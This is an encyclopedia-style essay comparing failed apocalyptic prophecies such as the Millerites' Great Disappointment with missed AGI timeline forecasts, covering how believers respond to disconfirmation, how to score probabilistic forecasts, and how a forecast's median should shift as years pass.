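# Failed Apocalyptic Prophecy and Missed AGI Forecasts

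## What counts as a failed prophecy and what counts as a missed forecast

A failed prophecy is a prediction, usually a religious one, of an event that did not happen by the time the prophet gave. A missed forecast is the secular counterpart, but forecasters today mostly attach probabilities to their dates, so a date can pass without proving them wrong.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI that matches people across most intellectual work. Some credible forecasters, including leaders of the top AI companies, expect it within one to four years, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organization RAND. Critics compare such forecasts to failed prophecies, replying that people have expected the end of the world, or its renewal, many times before. *The AI Apocalypse* (Thelot, 2026)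 says the AI apocalypse "is no different than the ones of yesteryears". Some critics add that believers in near-term AGI will explain away each missed date, as members of apocalyptic sects supposedly do. Whether they are right depends on how people behave after disconfirmation, meaning that a predicted event did not occur by the date given or that evidence clearly counts against the prediction.

### Millenarian movements

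A millenarian movement is a group that expects the present world to end or change completely soon, usually all at once. The name comes from the Book of Revelation, in which Christ and the resurrected martyrs reign for a thousand years before the last judgment, but scholars now apply it far more widely. The encyclopedia entry *Millenarism* defines such movements by their expectation of "imminent, total, ultimate, this-worldly, collective salvation". "Total" here means a complete transformation rather than just an improvement, and "collective" means that the faithful are saved as a group.

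Later writers have loosened several of these terms. CenSAMM's *Millenarianism, Millennialism, Chiliasm, and Millenarism* (2021), an entry in a reference work on apocalyptic movements, includes secular groups and allows for salvation in heaven as well as on earth. Svenungsson, in *Millenarianism*, notes that any exact definition must be partly stipulative. Whether people who expect AGI soon are millenarian therefore depends partly on how the word is defined, but what they do when a predicted date passes is a factual question and easier to check.

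The Millerites, an American Protestant movement of some 50,000 people, are one example. Their founder, the Bible student William Miller, calculated that the world would end in October 1843, then twice moved the date, both times to 1844, as Melton recounts in *Spiritualization and Reaffirmation* (1985). On 22 October 1844, believers gathered to meet Christ and waited until midnight, but he did not come. The episode became known as the Great Disappointment.

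Some movements name a very close date or expect the millennium any day, while others regard it as near but not immediate. Without a date, believers never face a particular day when they must admit that nothing happened. But Melton observes that a specific, visible event draws people in, and that converts recognize the risk they take by believing in it.

### Artificial general intelligence

Definitions of AGI differ in how much the machine must be able to do, how well it must do it, and whether it must also have changed the economy. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically ...". Sarma and colleagues list eight definitions in use. One of the least demanding requires a system that can carry out most professions as well as a typical person. A stricter one requires it to match the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks,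 and the most sweeping requires a change in the world as large as the Industrial Revolution.

More evidence about what AI can do may not settle whether it counts as AGI. When researchers reported "sparks" of AGI in a model in 2023, both sides largely agreed on what the model did but disagreed on whether it counted, according to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a paper on how to adjudicate such claims. Hanna and Bender (2025) argue in *The Myth of AGI* that the definitions mainly serve the economic interests of the people who offer them. Whatever the motives behind the definitions, two people who both forecast "AGI by 2030" may be predicting different events.

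### Timeline forecasts and the median

A timeline forecast gives the probability that a stated AI milestone will be reached by each of several dates. Suppose in December 2026 a forecaster gives AGI, on some fixed definition, a 5% chance of arriving by the end of 2027, 26% by the end of 2030, 50% by the end of 2034 and 80% by the end of 2050. The remaining 20% is the chance that it arrives later or never. These figures are invented, but the shape is common.

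The median is the date by which the forecaster gives the milestone a 50% chance of being reached, here the end of 2034. Newspapers tend to report it as the date on which the forecaster "predicts" AGI. This is misleading because the forecaster thinks AGI is just as likely not to have arrived by then, and because the median need not be the most likely year. In the example, each year from 2028 to 2030 has about a 7% chance, more than any later year, but the long tail of late dates pushes the median to 2034.

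Miller put all his probability on one day, so when the sun rose on 23 October 1844 he had none left for later years. The invented forecaster, by contrast, gave a 95% chance that there would be no AGI by 1 January 2028. If there is still none on 1 January 2035, the forecaster will have lost no more than an even bet.

Probabilistic forecasters can still fail. Someone who gave AGI a 95% chance of arriving by the end of 2025 has nearly as little excuse as Miller had. But a critic has to find out what probability a forecaster gave before counting a missed date against them.

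### What people can do when the date has passed

In Melton's summary, the sociologist Joseph Zygmunt proposed three ways religious groups adapt to a failed prophecy. They may admit they got the date wrong and set a new one, blame some force for interfering with the cosmic timetable, or deny that the prophecy failed at all. This list leaves out people who give up and forecasters who change a probability. The table gives a fuller list of five responses, each with a sign an outsider could look for.

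| Response | What the person does | Observable sign |
|---|---|---|
| Abandonment | Gives up the belief | Says that it was wrong, or stops acting on it and promoting it; sets no new date |
| Postponement | Moves the date and leaves the rest of the belief, and the confidence in it, unchanged | A new date with the old arguments and the old certainty |
| Reinterpretation | Says that the event did happen, in a different or invisible form | A new account of what the prediction meant, which nobody offered before the date |
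| Doubling down | Holds the belief with equal or greater confidence, or promotes it harder | Stated confidence no lower than before, or more recruiting and publicity than before |
| Revision | Changes the stated probabilities, earlier or later, for stated reasons, and acknowledges the earlier error | Old and new figures on record, with the evidence that moved them |

The Millerites responded in several of these ways. Some followers postponed the event, reworking the chronology and choosing new dates, including 1854. Hiram Edson, who had waited through the night of 22 October, came to believe that Miller had the right day but the wrong event. He believed Christ had entered the inner part of a sanctuary in heaven on that date and would come to earth later. This is a clear case of reinterpretation, because nobody could check the new claim. Miller himself said "I confess my error and acknowledge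 my disappointment". Such a confession could count as abandonment or revision, depending on what the person goes on to believe.

Secular experts have similar habits. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) describes two defences that political forecasters use when events go against them. In the "off-on-timing" defence, the forecaster says the predicted event will still happen eventually, which postpones it without setting a new date. In the "close-call" defence, the forecaster says the event almost happened. This second excuse can accompany several of the responses in the table, and it is sometimes true.

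The rows of the table overlap in practice. Postponement and reinterpretation concern the content of the prediction, while doubling down concerns the confidence and effort behind it. A preacher who names a new date with undiminished certainty has both postponed and, in the weaker sense, doubled down. In the stronger sense, doubling down means that belief or recruiting increases. Showing an increase requires a measurement from before the date, because a group that seeks newspaper coverage the week after its prophecy fails may have been seeking it all along.

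Postponement and revision are even easier to confuse, because both can produce a later date. AI 2027 is a 2025 scenario of very rapid AI progress whose forecasters have since changed their dates, but that change alone does not show which category it belongs in. That depends on whether they published probabilities beforehand, explained the change, and admitted that the old figures were off. It also helps to know whether a forecaster ever moves dates earlier. Someone who only adds years after a disappointment looks more like the followers who settled on 1854 than someone whose estimates move in both directions as evidence comes in does.

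Melton notes that individuals, even thoughtful leaders, may leave after a prophecy fails while the group survives. An observer who arrives later will meet only those who stayed, and may conclude that everyone kept the faith. This survivorship bias can also distort the picture of AI forecasters if those who quietly drop the subject aren't counted.

### When an AGI forecast counts as disconfirmed

No one can call an AGI forecast disconfirmed without knowing its milestone, its date, its probability, and an agreed way to tell whether the milestone was met.

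Whether a forecast has missed depends on which milestone it predicted. In a survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues cite, the median estimate for when machines would outperform humans at every task was 2047, while the median for the full automation of labour was 2116. Much of that gap presumably reflects the difference between machines being able to do a job and machines actually doing it across the economy, though question framing alone can shift estimates for the same milestone by ten to fifteen years. Sarma and colleagues therefore separate the first existence of a capability, its wide deployment, and the transformation of society. If a forecaster predicted only that a capability would exist, the fact that society has not been transformed does not make the forecast wrong.

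"Soon" and "in our lifetime" are too vague to serve as dates. A year in a title or headline may be a median, the most likely year or an illustration. People leave out the probability more often than any other item. Tetlock and colleagues point out that "might happen" can mean a probability as low as 0.1 or as high as 0.9, depending on context. A forecaster who uses such words can claim credit if the event occurs and deny having predicted it if it does not.

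With a number in hand, failure becomes a matter of degree. Tetlock and colleagues used the Brier score, which for a single yes-or-no question is

(p − o)²

where p is the probability the forecaster gave and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. If AGI fails to arrive by a certain date, a forecaster who had given it 95% scores 0.90, one who had given it 50% scores 0.25, and one who had given it 10% scores 0.01. It would be odd to describe all three as having missed.

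A single score is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill. The tournament that Tetlock and colleagues describe had more than 200 questions, so luck could average out. The arrival of AGI is one event, and Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. The best available substitute is to score forecasters on the smaller milestones they predicted on the way to AGI.

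The last condition is an agreed test, which was missing when two technology executives claimed AGI in September 2026. After OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, declared that "AGI has arrived", and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that he personally thought "we're there". AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither of them gave a definition, a test or a threshold. Researchers have no generally accepted test either. Astra scored 99.9% in one setup of ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, and 62.7% in the standard setup, but the organization that runs the puzzles had already cautioned that even a perfect result would not prove AGI. The AI critic Gary Marcus judged Huang's claim against ten very different tasks that he and the policy researcher Miles Brundage had written down beforehand.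 They counted success on at least eight as strong evidence of generality, though others may disagree with their choice of tasks.

AGI forecasts fall into three groups. A forecast is missed if its date has passed, the forecaster had given the milestone a high probability, and the milestone has not been met by the forecaster's own definition. It is still open if its date lies ahead, as 2047 does. It is disputed if informed people disagree about whether the milestone has been reached and the forecaster left no test to settle the question. As of December 2026, this is the case for "AGI" with no further definition. Musser writes in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that by some older definitions AGI arrived several years ago, while by others today's systems still lack essential faculties.

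A single statement can fall into more than one group. According to CDAMM's *Artificial Intelligence and Technological Millenarianism*, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge predicted in 1993 that greater-than-human intelligence would most likely appear within thirty years, and no later than 2030. The thirty years ended in 2023, but the 2030 limit has not yet passed.

A sceptic who was 95% sure that a milestone was decades away has also missed if it arrives next year, and can respond in the same five ways. Sceptics reinterpret by raising the bar. When a machine does what they said it could not do, they say that this was never the real test. Musser recalls that AI researchers used to redraw the boundary between human and machine with every advance, from chess to chatbots. Sometimes they had good reason, because a task turned out to need less intelligence than everyone had supposed. Writing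 down a definition of the milestone beforehand is the best protection against redrawing the boundary for convenience.

The comparison between AGI forecasters and apocalyptic movements depends on two questions of fact. The first is whether groups usually double down when a prophecy fails. The common belief that they do rests largely on one small group that expected a flood in 1954, but Kelly (2025) reports in *Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”* that this group dissolved. In *Failed Prophecies Are Fatal* (2023), he also disputes the wider claim that religious groups generally survive such failures. The second question is whether AI forecasters double down, both those who expected AGI by now and those who expected it to be far away.

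## The argument that belief in near-term AGI resembles an apocalyptic movement

Scholars of religion were comparing AI forecasts with apocalyptic belief well before companies built their business plans around AGI. Robert Geraci, a professor of religious studies, noticed the likeness in the early 2000s and later named it "Apocalyptic AI". Journalists, engineers and essayists have since turned what began as a description into an objection to such forecasts.

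Critics who make this argument tend to treat four separate claims as one. The first is that the story people tell about AGI resembles a religious apocalypse, and the second is that believing it meets the same emotional needs. Some critics add that believers behave like members of a sect. Others hold that nothing could refute the belief, because believers move the date whenever it passes. Any of these claims could be true without the others, and they need different kinds of evidence. Comparing texts is enough to establish that the two stories are alike, but finding out why people believe a story, or how they treat doubters, requires studying the people. Testing whether believers change their views in response to evidence requires a record of dated predictions.

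### The same story

In *Apocalyptic AI*, Geraci (2008) identified three elements of early Jewish and Christian apocalypticism: alienation from the present world, desire for a heavenly new one, and the transformation of humans so that they can live there in purified bodies. He found all three in popular science books on robotics and AI.

His main examples were the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who popularized Moravec's ideas. Both expected computing power to grow exponentially until machines far surpassed people, who would have to merge with them to keep up. Geraci and Robinson (2019), in *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism*, match these ideas with their religious counterparts. The alienation comes from having brains that learn slowly and bodies that die. The heavenly world is a universe devoted to computation, which Moravec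 called the "Mind Fire", and people enter it by uploading their minds into machines. The order of events is also similar. In Revelation, Jesus reigns on earth for a thousand years before the earth is finally destroyed and the New Jerusalem is created, while in Apocalyptic AI, technology produces a paradise on earth before machines replace biological life.

The resemblance is not exact. Susannah Crockford, in her entry for CDAMM, a dictionary of apocalyptic and millenarian movements, points out that the present world is condemned as evil in Jewish and Christian apocalypses but seen as merely ignorant and inadequate in the AI version. Evolution and technology also replace God as the force that moves history, but the transformation is inevitable in both versions.

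Public statements about AI still have much of this tone. The Immanent Frame's *Beginning the Intelligence Age* (2026), an essay on such announcements, quotes the investor Marc Andreessen's creed of "becoming fully human" through generative AI. In Value the Markets' *AI Apocalypse?*, Geraci says the language has hardly changed since he began studying it, but that "what was once very weird is kind of everywhere".

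However, the likeness Geraci found does not automatically extend to forecasters who have dropped most of the apocalyptic story. The books he studied contain promises of purified bodies, which are absent from a table of probabilities for the year in which AI will automate software engineering.

People who expect AI to kill everyone fit the pattern even less well, at least on a strict definition. *Millennial tendencies in responses to apocalyptic threats* (Hughes, 2008) defines millennialism as the expectation that a redeemer will come and that a perfect world will replace this one, and people who expect extinction expect neither. Crockford's looser definition covers sudden destruction as well as sudden perfection. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (Ben Landau-Taylor, 2026) sets Christian millenarians aside partly because of this difference and compares the fear of AI with other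 modern fears of technology.

Looser schemes fit almost anything. In the sequence Thelot sets out for Just Tech, a time of trials leads to a threat to human survival and then to a rescue, which in secular versions may be a last-minute breakthrough or a change in how people regulate a technology. The history of the ozone layer roughly fits this sequence. Certain industrial chemicals were destroying the layer, scientists raised the alarm, and governments restricted the chemicals. The damage was real, so fitting the sequence doesn't show that a threat is imaginary.

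Geraci once treated the likeness as a reason for doubt, writing in the essay *Engineering Prophecies* (2018) that the parallels "call into question the likelihood of transcendent machines", since no apocalyptic vision has yet come true. Thelot goes further and concludes that the warnings matter less for policy than as "an expression of repressed ancient anxieties". Hughes drew a milder conclusion, arguing in an abstract that people who know the typical biases of millennialism can separate "grounded assessments of catastrophic risks" from the psychological baggage that comes with them. Cannon reproduces the abstract in *James Hughes on Apocalypticism and Millennialism* (2008).

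Hughes has the stronger argument. An idea's religious origins would count heavily against it if there were no other reason to believe it. But Moravec and Kurzweil based their dates on trends in computing, and Geraci admits that this is "at least more promising" than trusting a vision seen at night. To show that they were wrong, a critic has to show that the trends will stop or that faster computers will not lead to what they predicted. Geraci made both objections, on grounds that have nothing to do with religion. He argued that exponential growth cannot last, and that the leap from the robots and email software of his day to godlike machines was larger than its proponents admitted.

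### The same needs

In *How AGI became the most consequential conspiracy theory of our time*, published in MIT Technology Review, Heaven (2025) compares AGI mainly with a conspiracy theory, though he concedes that the analogy is imperfect and that AI researchers have achieved "very real, often jaw-dropping results". Much of his case concerns what people gain from the belief. Shannon Vallor, who studies the ethics of technology at the University of Edinburgh, told him that AGI restores many people's lost optimism about progress, and that the idea of "giving birth to machine gods" flatters those who work on it. Jeremy Cohen, who studies conspiracy thinking in technology circles, saw a parallel with the New Age movement of the 1970s and 1980s, whose adherents thought humanity was about to enter an era of peace and expanded consciousness.

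Landau-Taylor argues that the fear of AI meets an existing need, writing that "the demand for techno-apocalypses is much greater than the supply". He says that since the world wars, most people in the West have assumed that humanity will destroy itself with technology, so any new account of how this will happen finds an audience.

An explanation that covers both the hope of paradise and the fear of extinction may be too flexible to explain much. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known advocate of the view that superhuman AI would kill everyone, has put the chance of catastrophe at 99.5%, a belief that is unlikely to comfort him. The anthropologist Beth Singler's answer, as Geraci and Robinson summarize it, is that both the hope and the fear are rooted in anxiety.

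People's anxiety or sense of purpose may influence whether they believe AGI is near. To test this, a study would need to measure these traits before people formed a view on AGI, then check whether they predicted people's later beliefs after allowing for technical knowledge. The critics instead offer interviews and history, which make the idea plausible but can't rule out the more ordinary explanation that many believers changed their minds because they saw AI improve.

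Emotional needs can also explain disbelief. David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal who thought AGI was maybe five years away, told Heaven that it was "completely backwards" to call this an article of faith, because the sceptics were the ones denying the obvious. Hughes thought that millennial habits of mind could lead people to underestimate catastrophic risks as well as overestimate them. Cannon lists the dangers Hughes warned of as utopian optimism, apocalyptic pessimism, fatalist passivity and exclusive messianism. An executive who assumes that AGI will turn out well could be accused of bias, and so could an activist who thinks doom is certain. Both have reason to check their estimates, but we can't tell from the list whose estimate is further off.

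### The same behaviour

Ben Recht, who teaches a graduate seminar on forecasting, writes in *The Doom Franchise* (2026) that he lives in the San Francisco Bay Area among a "millenarian death cult warning of a coming machine god".

Heaven gives some examples of cult-like behaviour. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI cofounder and its former chief scientist, reportedly led chants of "Feel the AGI!" at team meetings. Researchers who took AGI for granted seemed to Heaven to know something he didn't, but none could tell him what. Cohen told him about People Unlimited, an Arizona community whose members believed they were immortal. When some of them died, including two of the founders, the others decided that the dead must have done something wrong, so that "every death was a suicide".

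The Arizona case is a clear example of reinterpretation. Cohen says he sees many parallels in talk about AGI, but the relevant one would be an equally specific case of AI researchers explaining away a failure. The chants are weak evidence of a resemblance, since many sales teams also chant.

Landau-Taylor mentions that people who expect an apocalypse may give money to activists, decide against having children or stop saving for retirement. These sacrifices show the belief is sincere. But a sensible person might also consider making them if the belief were true, so they don't distinguish a sect from a group that has correctly identified a danger.

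A stronger test would examine whether colleagues shun AI researchers who stop believing in near-term AGI, and whether start-ups or political campaigns that predict no apocalypse treat their own doubters any better. None of these critics makes that comparison.

Their reporting suggests a quarrelsome field more than a sect. Krueger thinks that companies are on track to build machines that will kill everybody, and wants them to stop immediately. Ben Goertzel, whose book popularized the term AGI, is still trying to build such a system but doubts that large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, will lead to one. In 2026 a junior researcher named Jacob Coxon left Anthropic, accusing it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives", as the science writer Philip Ball recounts in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*. Believing in AGI also no longer cuts people off from the society around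 them. Goertzel half-jokingly complained to Heaven that working on it is now "what your grandma tells you to do to get a job".

### A belief that nothing could refute

Heaven calls AGI a "shape-shifting idea" that nobody can debunk. He writes that people can't agree on what it is and that "deadlines come and go with a shrug". His example is the summer of 2025, when OpenAI's model GPT-5 disappointed many enthusiasts. By his account, they moved their dates back instead of concluding that AGI was out of reach, or at least out of reach for language models. Whether a later date is an evasion depends partly on the probabilities people gave beforehand, which he does not report.

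Landau-Taylor complains that careful writers discuss only possible scenarios and models, so they are "never publicly proven wrong". Activists and journalists then drop the caveats and frighten the public with the vivid scenarios, often with the careful writers' approval. Yudkowsky avoids this problem by refusing to name dates.

These complaints are fair about some beliefs but not others. No missed date could refute the claim that AGI will eventually arrive, but some predictions are specific enough to fail. According to CDAMM, Kurzweil predicted in 1999 that computers would match the human brain in processing power by 2019, and that by then there would be no sharp line between people and machines. There was still a sharp line in 2019. Critics who cite such predictions as failures cannot also claim that they are impossible to refute.

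A record of one person's AGI forecasts over many years would show whether the predicted dates change with new evidence. If a forecaster said in 2020, 2023 and 2026 that AGI was five years away, the constant gap would suggest that the forecast had some purpose other than prediction. One such purpose could be recruitment. A senior executive at an AI company told MIT Technology Review that AGI always needs to be six months to a year away, because if it were any further off, companies could not recruit people from the trading firm Jane Street. A gap that shrinks over the years, or changes after particular results, would be evidence against this explanation.

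Critics disagree about whether believers keep their belief when a predicted apocalypse fails to arrive. Landau-Taylor thinks the public waits twenty or thirty years, then quietly abandons the belief without admitting error, leaving only a few holdouts. He dates the popular fear of AI from the release of ChatGPT in 2022, so by his estimate people would not tire of it until at least 2042.

### Which earlier predictions to count

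The comparison is persuasive in large part because no predicted apocalypse has happened. Forecasters often begin by collecting similar past cases, called a reference class, and using the share of successes as a first estimate. But any prediction belongs to many reference classes, which give different estimates.

Landau-Taylor considers only popular fears that technology would end civilization, and he finds none before 1918, even during the Industrial Revolution. Nineteenth-century intellectuals worried that coal would run out, but the "coal question" made almost no impression on the public. After the First World War, popular fears that technology would end civilization were widespread. The table summarizes his account of the main ones.

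| Feared cause | When the fear spread | What has happened since |
|---|---|---|
| Ever more destructive weapons | After 1918 | The Second World War killed about 7% of Europe's people, but civilization survived |
| Nuclear explosions and fallout | After 1945 | No nuclear war; nobody built the "cobalt bomb" meant to poison the whole earth |
| Overpopulation | From 1968 | Food became more abundant |
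| Exhaustion of resources | From 1972 | Metals, minerals and fossil fuels became more abundant |
| Pollution | From 1972 | Wealthy countries required industry to clean up |
| Nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities blocks sunlight | 1980s | No nuclear war; smoke from later fires did not behave as the models predicted |
| Global warming that leaves the planet uninhabitable | From the late 1980s | Warming continues, but he expects disruption far short of this |

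A simple way to turn such a record into a probability is Laplace's rule of succession. If s of n past predictions came true, the estimated chance that the next one will is

(s + 1) / (n + 2)

With no successes in seven cases, the rule gives one in nine, or about 11%, and with none in 200 religious prophecies, it gives about 0.5%. The rule assumes that the cases are all alike, which they are not, so neither figure is a reliable forecast. The gap between them comes entirely from the choice of class. Landau-Taylor's class is also less reassuring than it first appears, because most people would consider an 11% chance of losing civilization a very serious risk.

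It is also doubtful that several of the seven were failures. Scientists warned that a nuclear war would cause a nuclear winter, and there hasn't been a nuclear war. Leaving out both nuclear fears raises the estimate to one in seven. Pollution fell in part because governments acted on the warnings, and a warning that people heed will look mistaken afterwards. The fears of the 1930s were partly right. The former prime minister Stanley Baldwin warned the British parliament of a next war in which "European civilisation is wiped out, as it will be", by air power. Civilization survived, but cities were bombed much as he and others had feared.

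A record of past predictions of human extinction can contain only failures, because nobody would be left to record one that came true. This does not apply to prophecies of a new golden age, whose success people would have noticed.

Believers in near-term AGI prefer other comparisons. When Heaven asked Goertzel why so many people were sceptical, Goertzel cited powered flight and electrical power, which "loads of wise pundits" had called impossible. His examples are as selective as the critics', since they include only inventions that worked. The history of AI is a less favourable comparison. Landau-Taylor recalls earlier periods when specialists thought they were close to general intelligence, but the field then entered an "AI winter" of disappointment.

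When reference classes disagree, people have to rely more on evidence about the case at hand. Landau-Taylor accepts this and says that people should judge each predicted apocalypse on its technical merits. AI forecasts differ greatly from religious prophecy in this respect. AI researchers can test each new model on the same tasks as the last one, while the Millerites had no way to measure in the spring of 1844 whether Christ was closer than he had been a year earlier. Geraci made the point in 2018 when he called technological progress "quantifiable", though he warned that charts of past progress cannot account for surprises or economic limits.

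Such measurements can count against either side. Crockford's entry for CDAMM relies on the AI researcher François Chollet, who argued in 2017 that AI was so specialized that a program built to play Go could do nothing else. He expected roughly linear progress and no intelligence explosion, a runaway process in which machines design ever better machines. General-purpose models have since made his point about specialization outdated, but the dispute about an intelligence explosion remains open.

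### Computation and false objectivity

Recht grants that doomsday groups are nothing new, but he finds this group's use of scientific computation new, and says it gives the group's forecasts an "illusory objectivity through charts, numbers, and simulations". His precedents are two books about population and resources. In *The Population Bomb* (1968), the zoologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that the world would run out of food in the 1970s. *The Limits to Growth* (1972) then made similar fears seem more scientific with a computer simulation called World3. Recht thinks AI doomsayers use the same reasoning, that something is growing exponentially and everyone will die if nobody stops it.

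Landau-Taylor makes a similar charge with examples from AI. In 2020 the researcher Ajeya Cotra published a long analysis of when "transformative AI" would arrive. To simplify the analysis, she assumed a path to it that she called "relatively unrealistic". Katja Grace, who surveys AI researchers about their field, has collected many predictions of superhuman AI. Landau-Taylor sees no reason to think that a collection of such guesses is informative, and cites the forecasting researchers Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock in support. He suspects that the experts behind the numbers simply feel that such AI is coming soon.

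Ehrlich is the better of Recht's precedents because he predicted a worldwide famine in a specific decade, and it did not come. According to Landau-Taylor, the *Limits to Growth* researchers made clear that they were offering a model of how things might go. To count their book as a failed prophecy, a critic would need to find in it a definite prediction with a date, and neither Recht nor Landau-Taylor quotes one.

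Recht's argument is also difficult to reconcile with his view of climate change. He writes that climate activists have also spent decades spreading fear of doom with the help of exponentials and supercomputers, yet he is "more sympathetic" to them and describes their scenarios as consistent with centuries of evidence. If a computed warning can rest on good evidence, the fault must lie in untested assumptions rather than in the computing, and critics have to identify those assumptions model by model, as Landau-Taylor does with Cotra's model.

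Part of Recht's objection is political and would stand even if the forecasts were accurate. He borrows the phrase "technologies of hubris" from Sheila Jasanoff, who, in his summary, argues that quantified forecasts give experts too much authority over decisions that partly depend on values. This argument supports letting more people into the debate about AI, but it isn't evidence about whether AGI is near.

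Giving numbers also makes it easier to show that a forecaster was wrong. Heaven complains that talk of AGI is too vague to refute, while Recht complains that it is more precise than forecasters can honestly be. A forecaster who gives AGI a 30% chance of arriving by 2030 may have little basis for that number, but anyone can score it later, which they couldn't do with a feeling that AGI is near.

### Forecasts as company plans

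Recht also argues that AI scenarios such as *AI 2027* are "design documents, not forecasts". He says they draw on conversations with engineers and speeches by executives and investors, so their predictions are really targets for companies with trillions of dollars to spend. It is hardly impressive when such predictions come true, because the companies are paying to make that happen. He thinks people should worry less about the forecasts than about the desires behind them.

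Other critics also trace the story to the industry. *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (O'Sullivan, 2025) objects to technology "prophets" who present godlike AI as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can keep it safe. Ball argues that AI companies have imposed the story of human extinction on everyone else, and that the real counter-argument is about this framing, not the probabilities. He does not liken anyone to a sect, and his argument does not depend on that comparison. Comparing a group to a millenarian movement assumes that its members sincerely believe the story, but a company that spreads the story because it is good for business may not believe it.

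If Recht is right about the plans, he has weakened his own comparison. Miller's followers could not bring Christ to earth by raising more money, but an AI company that spends enough may well get some of what it predicts, and the prediction helps to raise the money. Heaven reports that Yudkowsky is credited with introducing the investor Peter Thiel to the founders of DeepMind, and that Thiel became one of the company's first big backers. In 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate AGI. A warning that helps to bring about what it warns of has little in common with Miller's arithmetic. Large engineering projects would be a closer match, since they are often completed, though often late.

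Some religious groups did try to build the new world themselves. Crockford describes the nineteenth-century Oneida Community, whose leader, John Humphrey Noyes, matched couples by their physical and spiritual qualities to breed better human beings. The community broke up in 1881. The Raelians, who believe that extraterrestrials created humanity by cloning, regard cloning as the key to immortality. They set up a company to clone people and claimed to have produced five babies by February 2003. Both groups were sincere and worked at their goals, but they had no method that could deliver what they promised. Whether the AI companies have such a method is an engineering question.

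Geraci approached that question using a distinction by Nick Montfort, a scholar of digital media, between writing about the future and "future making", which means building working systems that suit the people who use them. Montfort's example was Douglas Engelbart, whose oN-Line System introduced the computer mouse and pointed towards the internet. Geraci thought in 2018 that the prophets of AI had made very little of the future by this standard. Moravec had gone to work on warehouse robots for a company that went bankrupt, and Kurzweil's team at Google was writing software to suggest quick replies to emails. AI has since gone far beyond suggested replies, but the test is still a good one.

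Even a successful plan would fulfil only part of a scenario like *AI 2027*. Companies have targets for what their systems will be able to do. Recht insists that technologists also want a machine god to rule the earth, "either by killing us all or making us pets", citing what they have been saying for decades. But in 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Even if one doubts their sincerity, extinction is clearly not one of their targets. The argument about design documents therefore applies much less to forecasts of what AI will do to people than to forecasts of what it will be able to do.

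A missed AGI date would also mean something different from a missed date for the Second Coming. When Christ did not come on 22 October 1844, the fault had to lie in Miller's reading of the Bible. A company can miss a target because its method does not work or because it runs short of money, chips or electricity. Only a failed method would be a reason to think that AGI is further away than the technology had suggested.

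## How far a missed date should change a forecast

When forecasters move an AGI date later, critics such as Heaven take it as a sign that nothing could refute their forecasts. The essay *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble* compares such forecasters with Elon Musk, who has said every year since around 2018 that Tesla was about a year from full autonomy.

Forecasters sometimes move a date later to avoid admitting a mistake. But anyone who spreads probability over many years has to move their median later once the early years pass without AGI, even if nothing else has changed. The right size for that shift can be calculated with elementary probability.

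### Crossing off the early years

Suppose that at the start of 2026 a forecaster gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving in each year from 2026 to 2035. The first five years add up to 50%, so the median is the end of 2030. Then 2026 and 2027 pass without AGI. The forecaster crosses them off, and the remaining eight years have to share the full 100%. *A Theoretical Model for Grit in Pursuing Ambitious Ends* (2025), a paper on when to persist with something that may never pay off, gives the rule for each step: divide the probability of every remaining period by

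1 − (the probability of the period that has just passed)

The probability for each remaining year therefore rises from 10% to 11.1% after 2026, and to 12.5% after 2027. The four years from 2028 through 2031 then add up to 50%, so the median is now the end of 2031.

The forecaster's median date has moved back a year, although their theory of AI hasn't changed. They now put the chance of AGI by the end of 2030 at 37.5%, down from 50%. A newspaper report that gives only the median will leave out this drop.

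This forecaster's one mistake is being completely certain that AGI will arrive by the end of 2035. No number of years without AGI before then can reduce that certainty. *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search* (Falk, Lipson and Konold, 1994) compares this certainty to that of Sherlock Holmes, who is sure that one of six busts of Napoleon hides a pearl and stays sure as he finds one bust after another empty.

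A more careful forecaster keeps some probability for "later or never". If the chance of AGI within n equally likely years is L, then after i empty years

chance within the remaining years = L(n − i) / (n − iL)

chance in the next year = L / (n − iL)

If an 80% chance of AGI is spread evenly over the ten years to 2035, five years without AGI lower the chance of AGI by 2035 from 80% to 67% but raise the chance for the next year from 8% to 13%. Most people find it hard to see that both changes happen together. Falk and her colleagues gave 61 students problems of this kind, about a letter missing from a desk and a bus that might not come, and only 12 got both directions right. So a forecaster could correctly say in 2031 that AGI by 2035 looks less likely than it used to, but that the chance for the next year is higher than it was for any earlier year, even though this may sound evasive.

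A forecaster can honestly keep predicting that AGI is the same number of years away. Someone who gives AGI a 13% chance of arriving each year, provided it has not arrived already, will always have a median about five years off. But this forecaster never asks whether 13% was too high. At that rate, the chance of twenty years passing without AGI is only 6%, so such a run would be a good reason to doubt the figure. Musk's record is worse, because even if "about a year away" meant only an even chance, the probability of seven failures in a row was 1 in 128.

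### When the forecaster is unsure which theory is right

Years that pass without AGI are also evidence about which theory of AI progress is correct. Suppose that at the start of 2026, someone thinks two views are equally likely. On the short view, AGI will arrive within five years, with a 20% chance in each year. On the long view, it will arrive within fifty years, with a 2% chance in each.

Two empty years had a 60% chance of happening if the short view is right and a 96% chance if the long view is right. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating on evidence, gives the short view a new probability of

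(0.5 × 0.60) / (0.5 × 0.60 + 0.5 × 0.96) = 0.30 / 0.78 ≈ 38%

The probability of the short view has fallen from 50% to about 38%, and that of the long view has risen by the same amount. The median moves much more, from the middle of 2030 to the end of 2036, because more than half of the remaining probability now lies in the long view's thin tail. The forecaster has only ruled out two years, though a critic who saw just the two medians might suspect panic or bad faith.

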